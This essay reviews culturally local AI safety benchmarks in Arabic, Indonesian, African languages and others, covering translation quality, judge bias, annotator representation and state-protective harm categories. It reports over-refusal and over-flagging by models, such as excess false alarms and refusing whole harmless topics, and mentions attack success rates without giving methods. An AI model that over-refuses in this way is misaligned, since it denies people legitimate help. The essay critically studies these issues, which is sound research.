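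For *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) asked 110 Arabic speakers to chat with language models for three months. Two experts then labelled about 12,000 of the resulting 120,000 prompts. About 90% of the labelled prompts are harmless, which makes the benchmark better than most for detecting false alarms. The prompts are not entirely natural, because the team gave participants a list of subjects and asked them to write some deliberately risky prompts.

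Mubarak and colleagues asked models to separate safe from harmful prompts and averaged the F1 scores for the two classes. GPT-4o got 89.0%. Four of the seven smaller models, including two made for Arabic, got between 35.3% and 48.6%. Because most of the prompts were harmless, a rule that called every prompt safe would have an F1 of about 95% for safe prompts and 0% for harmful ones, or 47% on average. The four models scored about the same as this rule or worse. Many models also wrote long replies instead of a label, so some of the low scores may come from not following instructions.

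### Can better translation do the job?

A poor translation can make a model look safe. Errors appeared in 71% of LinguaSafe's first Bengali translations and 36% of its first Malay ones, according to Mustafa and Wu. A language model then adapted the text to each culture and people corrected the result, which cut the error rates to 12% and 3%.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of well-translated prompts but only 5% of garbled ones, because it often can't tell what the user wants. With errors in 71% of the prompts, its measured rate of harmful answers is

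0.29 × 30% + 0.71 × 5% = 12%.

With errors in 12% of them, the rate is 27%. The model hasn't changed, but it now looks more than twice as dangerous.

LinguaSafe also tested for false alarms, where a model treats a harmless request as harmful. Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it raised false alarms more often. A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would have rated it safer in Arabic and Thai.

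RTP-LX extends RealToxicityPrompts to 28 languages, with professionals rewriting each prompt to suit the local culture. It found that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, labeled up to 40% of harmless texts toxic, while Llama Guard almost never did. Models' labels also agreed poorly with people's on subtle harm. Good translation can produce a useful test, but LinguaSafe still starts from English material and a largely Western list of harms, so it can't include a harm that nobody wrote down in English.

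### Formal and everyday Indonesian

Indonesians learn formal Indonesian at school, but many speak another variety or language at home. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) put the same 500 prompts into formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Native speakers corrected the initial machine translations. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the ten models they tested.

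| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI (for Indonesia) | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| SEA-LION (for Southeast Asia) | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| Sailor2 (for Southeast Asia) | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% |

SahabatAI was more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian. Building a model for a country evidently doesn't make it safe in every language people speak there. Colloquial Indonesian made much less difference. Across all ten models, the average rate of unsafe answers was 13.9% in formal Indonesian and 15.1% in colloquial Indonesian, so Mustafa and Wu overstate the difference when they call the colloquial rates substantially higher.

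GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own. It may favour its own style and may also misread Sundanese, which could explain part of the increase in the regional languages.

Azmi and colleagues then trained Sailor2 on about 2,000 prompts in formal Indonesian, paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o. Its unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 out of 500 in formal Indonesian, and from 196 to 45 in Javanese. Training on local prompts in one language apparently helped in a related one. But GPT-4o also graded the results, and the test has no harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so a model that refused to discuss a topic such as Javanese trance dancing at all would still score very well.

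### Labels from women's groups

*ALTO*, a dataset by Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), gives the best evidence of what local labels can add. It covers online abuse of women and gender minorities in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Civil society groups in Jordan, West Africa and Kenya ran tip lines on WhatsApp and similar apps, where people could forward abuse they had seen. The tip lines reached some of the private conversation that researchers usually can't collect. Few people used them in some regions, so the team also searched X for words the groups suggested.

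Three women, one of them a more experienced adjudicator, labelled the text in each language. They also changed the guidelines, which annotators who follow a company's guidelines rarely get to do. After the first rounds, they discussed their disagreements with the researchers and found that the guidelines didn't cover men who are insulted with slurs for women. They decided that such insults are gendered but usually not violence against women, and relabelled the earlier examples.

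The next table compares the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models with models that Zhang and colleagues trained partly on ALTO. "Harmless gendered text" is text that mentions women or uses a gendered word but isn't abusive.

| Language | Model | Abuse missed | Harmless gendered text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | gpt-oss-safeguard | 37.6% | 12% |
| | Trained on Arabic | 20.5% | 23% |
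| | Trained on all three languages | 16.3% | 59% |
| African French | gpt-oss-safeguard | 31.8% | 54% |
| | Trained on French | 21.3% | 45% |
| | Trained on all three languages | 12.5% | 79% |
| Swahili | gpt-oss-safeguard | 61.0% | 19% |
| | Trained on Swahili | 22.0% | 66% |
| | Trained on all three languages | 18.3% | 75% |

In French, training on French data reduced both missed abuse and false flags, so the model must have learned something about local abuse. The Swahili result is harder to interpret because the model missed far less abuse but flagged more than three times as much harmless gendered text, and lowering the flagging threshold can have much the same effect. Combining the languages increased over-flagging in all three. One model flagged a woman's remark that a man had taken her for a "go facile", West African slang for a promiscuous girl, although she was using the term to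 mock him.

These error rates don't apply to ordinary posts. The team used a model to pick many of the texts that it found hardest to classify, and over 40% of the test examples are abusive. Every model did much worse on more realistic collections, where about 7% of the examples are abusive.

### Harms that were not on the list

Of IndoSafety's 19 types of harm, 12 come from an existing English framework and seven are new:

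- stereotypes about ethnic groups and misrepresentation of their customs
- one-sided answers to unresolved historical controversies
- false or sensitive information about Indonesian people and organisations
- misuse of Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy
- support for regional separatism
- insults to religions and local beliefs
- presenting the supernatural as scientific fact

AfriHate's categories for the targets of hatred also include politics, which Jigsaw's identity lists left out. Politics is marked as a target in about three-quarters of the hateful Tigrinya tweets. A classifier that recognises hatred only of races, religions and similar groups could miss most of these. However, political and ethnic hatred can be hard to separate in Ethiopia because several parties represent an ethnic group.

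BengaliMoralBench relies the most on local writers. Mustafa and Wu report that 30 Bengali speakers wrote all 3,000 of its scenarios, on topics such as manners during power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. A translated American ethics test would not contain these questions. But many of them concern good behaviour more than harm, so a model that fails them may be tactless rather than dangerous.

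*XL-SafetyBench*, from May 2026, tests separately whether a model resists attempts to trick it into helping with serious wrongdoing, including the Korean deposit fraud, and whether it detects a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request. In one example of the second test, a user in Türkiye mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. Across 37 models, those that resisted tricks well were not always good at detecting taboos, so one score can't substitute for the other.

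### Do local questions find more failures?

Locally made harm categories probably help a benchmark find more failures, but the evidence is thin. Mustafa and Wu point to FLAMES, a benchmark that includes Chinese values such as harmony. ChatGPT gave bad answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. All three are in Chinese, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of language. The other two also use simpler prompts, and FLAMES may find more failures because its prompts were designed to be trickier, whether or not they involve Chinese values.

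IndoSafety allows a slightly fairer comparison, since the same model answered both local and general questions. In formal Indonesian, before the extra training, Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to 57 of the 123 local prompts (46%) and 144 of the other 377 (38%). The rate was higher still, at 61%, for general questions about misinformation. Local questions may be useful mainly because they reveal different failures, even if they don't reveal many more.

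A better experiment would give two teams the same budget and the same language. One team would translate and adapt an English test, and the other would write a new test from scratch. Native speakers could then match the two sets of prompts for difficulty and count the serious failures that each set exposed and the other did not.

### Costs and shortcuts

AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions and money from the Lacuna Fund, a charity that pays for datasets. Crowdwork platforms had no annotators for its languages, so the team recruited and trained its own. RTP-LX paid its translators between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, if a professional can adapt ten prompts an hour, adapting 1,000 prompts for each of 28 languages would take 2,800 hours and cost between $53,000 and $151,000, not including the labeling of answers.

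These sums are small for a large AI company but not for a university in Dhaka or Kigali. The work is also hard on the annotators, who read abuse for weeks. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to recognise signs of trauma before the work began, and Muhammad and colleagues let theirs quit at any time.

Language models can do some of the writing. *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compares ways to produce Javanese and Sundanese stories. People rated stories that models wrote from cultural cues just as true to the culture as stories by native writers, but less coherent and correct. This suggests that native speakers could save time by editing a model's drafts. Azmi and colleagues similarly wrote 321 prompts about Indonesian harms and had a model expand the set to 1,042.

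The shortcut has its own bias, however. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to write about some of the sensitive subjects, so Azmi and colleagues had to use a weaker model. A benchmark writer who used only the stronger models would get fewer questions on the subjects that the models' developers consider most dangerous.

### Scores that don't compare

Even if every country had a good local test, a company couldn't directly compare the scores across countries. In *XL-SafetyBench*, 64% of the attacks written for the United Arab Emirates succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 34% of those written for Türkiye. The model may be less safe in Arabic, or the Emirati attacks may be stronger.

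For each country, the benchmark covers 25 types of harm that are the same everywhere and another 25 that are local. Researchers can use the shared types to compare countries and the local ones to find national problems. Comparisons on the shared types are still imperfect because the questions contain local details, such as the names of banks and apps in a question about phone fraud, and some countries' versions may be harder.

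Weak models cause another problem, because a model that answers in nonsense hasn't helped the attacker but hasn't understood the danger either. *XL-SafetyBench* therefore counts nonsense and irrelevant replies separately from refusals. Among 27 local models, those that resisted more attacks also tended to give more irrelevant replies (the correlation between successful attacks and irrelevant replies was −0.81). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since successful attacks, refusals and irrelevant replies always add up to 100%. If all three varied equally, any two would have a correlation of −0.5. The stronger correlation observed here suggests that some local models look safe mainly because they don't understand the prompts.

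Judges can also distort comparisons. The *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025), which has 5,799 questions, about half of them specific to the Arab world, concluded that models are much less safe in Arabic than in English. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, disputes this. People who checked a sample of answers found that GPT-4o, the judge in both studies, had marked many safe ones as harmful. The Jais team reworded one of the judging questions to correct this. The team has an interest in Arabic models looking safe, but anyone can repeat the check by having Arabic speakers read the same answers.

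### Who speaks for a community?

Of AraSafe's 110 contributors, 74 came from Egypt and 23 from Syria. Five countries, including Saudi Arabia and Algeria, had one contributor each. Every contributor had a university degree. The team asked them to use their own dialects as well as standard Arabic, but about 84% of the prompts are in standard Arabic. The benchmark is certainly more Arab than a translated one, but much of it might be unfamiliar to, for example, a Moroccan who left school at 15.

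Smaller groups make this worse. In *XL-SafetyBench*, two people chose the final questions for each country, including India, which has 1.4 billion people. All 20 had degrees, and half were co-authors of the paper. They chose from candidates that a language model had found through web searches, so they couldn't easily add a taboo that nobody had written about online.

ALTO's annotators were all women because women are the main targets of the abuse being studied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out gay men and others who face the same abuse. Their partner organisations also campaign against this abuse, and a more conservative Jordanian woman might define it differently.

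I think someone always has to decide what counts as offensive, and two Indians are better placed than a committee in California to judge what offends Indians. But a benchmark with two annotators can show only that a model failed to notice something that two educated Indians consider offensive. To describe India more generally, it would need annotators of different castes, regions, religions and ages, and a report of where they disagreed.

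### Protecting people or governments

Some local categories protect the state as well as its citizens. Under IndoSafety, a model should refuse to support the separation of any territory from Indonesia. A Papuan who asks for help writing a peaceful speech for independence would presumably be refused. Scots make the same kind of speech openly, and few people would call it harmful. A benchmark that treats every such request as dangerous turns a government's position into a safety rule, and developers who train on it will spread that rule to millions of conversations.

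The category on Pancasila is easier to defend than its name suggests, because it covers answers that twist the state philosophy to justify discrimination, violence or human rights abuses. It can therefore protect minorities from the state's supporters, but whether it does depends on who decides which answers twist the philosophy.

Designers can include a repressive law in a benchmark without endorsing it. *XL-SafetyBench* has a category for legal risks, including laws against blasphemy and insulting a monarch. The model passes if it recognises the risk in a user's plan. Warning a tourist that a joke about the king could lead to prison protects the tourist, which is different from refusing to discuss the king in order to protect him. Designers could apply the same distinction to separatism by testing whether a model explains the legal danger and then helps with the peaceful speech.

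The *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* judges each answer on a controversial subject twice, once from the government's point of view and once from the opposition's, so the results show when a model satisfies only the government. Two viewpoints are too few for many countries, since a religious minority may distrust both sides.

Hate speech rules can also favour the powerful when moderators apply them unevenly. Muhammad and colleagues note that moderation in the Global South has often focused on prominent individuals while overlooking large campaigns against minorities. They ask people not to remove posts automatically using models trained on their data.

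### Can a test contain a culture?

Anthropologists have a more basic objection. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks treat culture as a set of fixed facts or shared values, while anthropologists see it as something people do, argue about and change. They examined 20 well-known cultural benchmarks and found six recurring faults:

1. The text comes from platforms whose users are mostly Western, urban and male.
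2. Countries stand in for cultures.
3. A few annotators stand in for a whole group.
4. Survey scales replace moral reasoning.
5. The majority's answer counts as the correct one.
6. Questions leave out the situation.

Local authorship fixes at most the first fault. A question that treats chrysanthemums as an unsuitable gift in France, because they are associated with death, can be entirely French and still present a custom as a rule. The flowers would upset some French people, while others would find the worry old-fashioned. Whether the gift is suitable may also depend on who gives it and why.

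AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help lead such projects from the start, that communities help write realistic scenarios, and that researchers watch how models behave in longer conversations. They chose their 20 benchmarks by hand and did not build a new one, so they can't show that their approach would find more harm. Their approach would also be slow. A company that releases a model every few months can't wait for two years of fieldwork in each country, though it could use results from existing fieldwork.

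Their criticism also applies less to harms such as instructions for forging a Korean property record, which are dangerous however one defines culture. It is strongest for manners, jokes and religious offence, where the disagreement is often the most important thing to know.

### Publishing labels by group

If disagreement is important, a benchmark should preserve it. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose "plural ground truths", where a dataset records several legitimate answers and marks where people dispute them. Muhammad and colleagues have taken a step towards this by releasing each annotator's label alongside the majority label. Like CREHate's separate labels for each country, these let users see disagreements that a single majority label would hide. If a dataset also records each annotator's gender, a site for women could use the women's labels.

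Publishing by group is harder than it sounds because most groups are too small. If half of a group would call a text harmful, the share measured with five annotators has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) = 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

Reducing this to 5 points takes 100 annotators per group for each text. Few projects could pay for that, so group labels are more reliable for patterns across hundreds of texts than for any single text.

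Someone also has to choose how to group the annotators. Grouping them by nationality would repeat the mistake of treating countries as cultures and would hide differences of class or religion. Publishing individual labels with some background on each annotator avoids this by letting other researchers regroup the labels, but it can also expose annotators. If a dataset like AraSafe had only one annotator from Yemen, the "Yemeni" label on a text about religion would be that person's own opinion, and anyone who knew who had taken part could identify them. If annotators live in a country that punishes blasphemy, the dataset's makers may have to combine small groups or leave out some labels.
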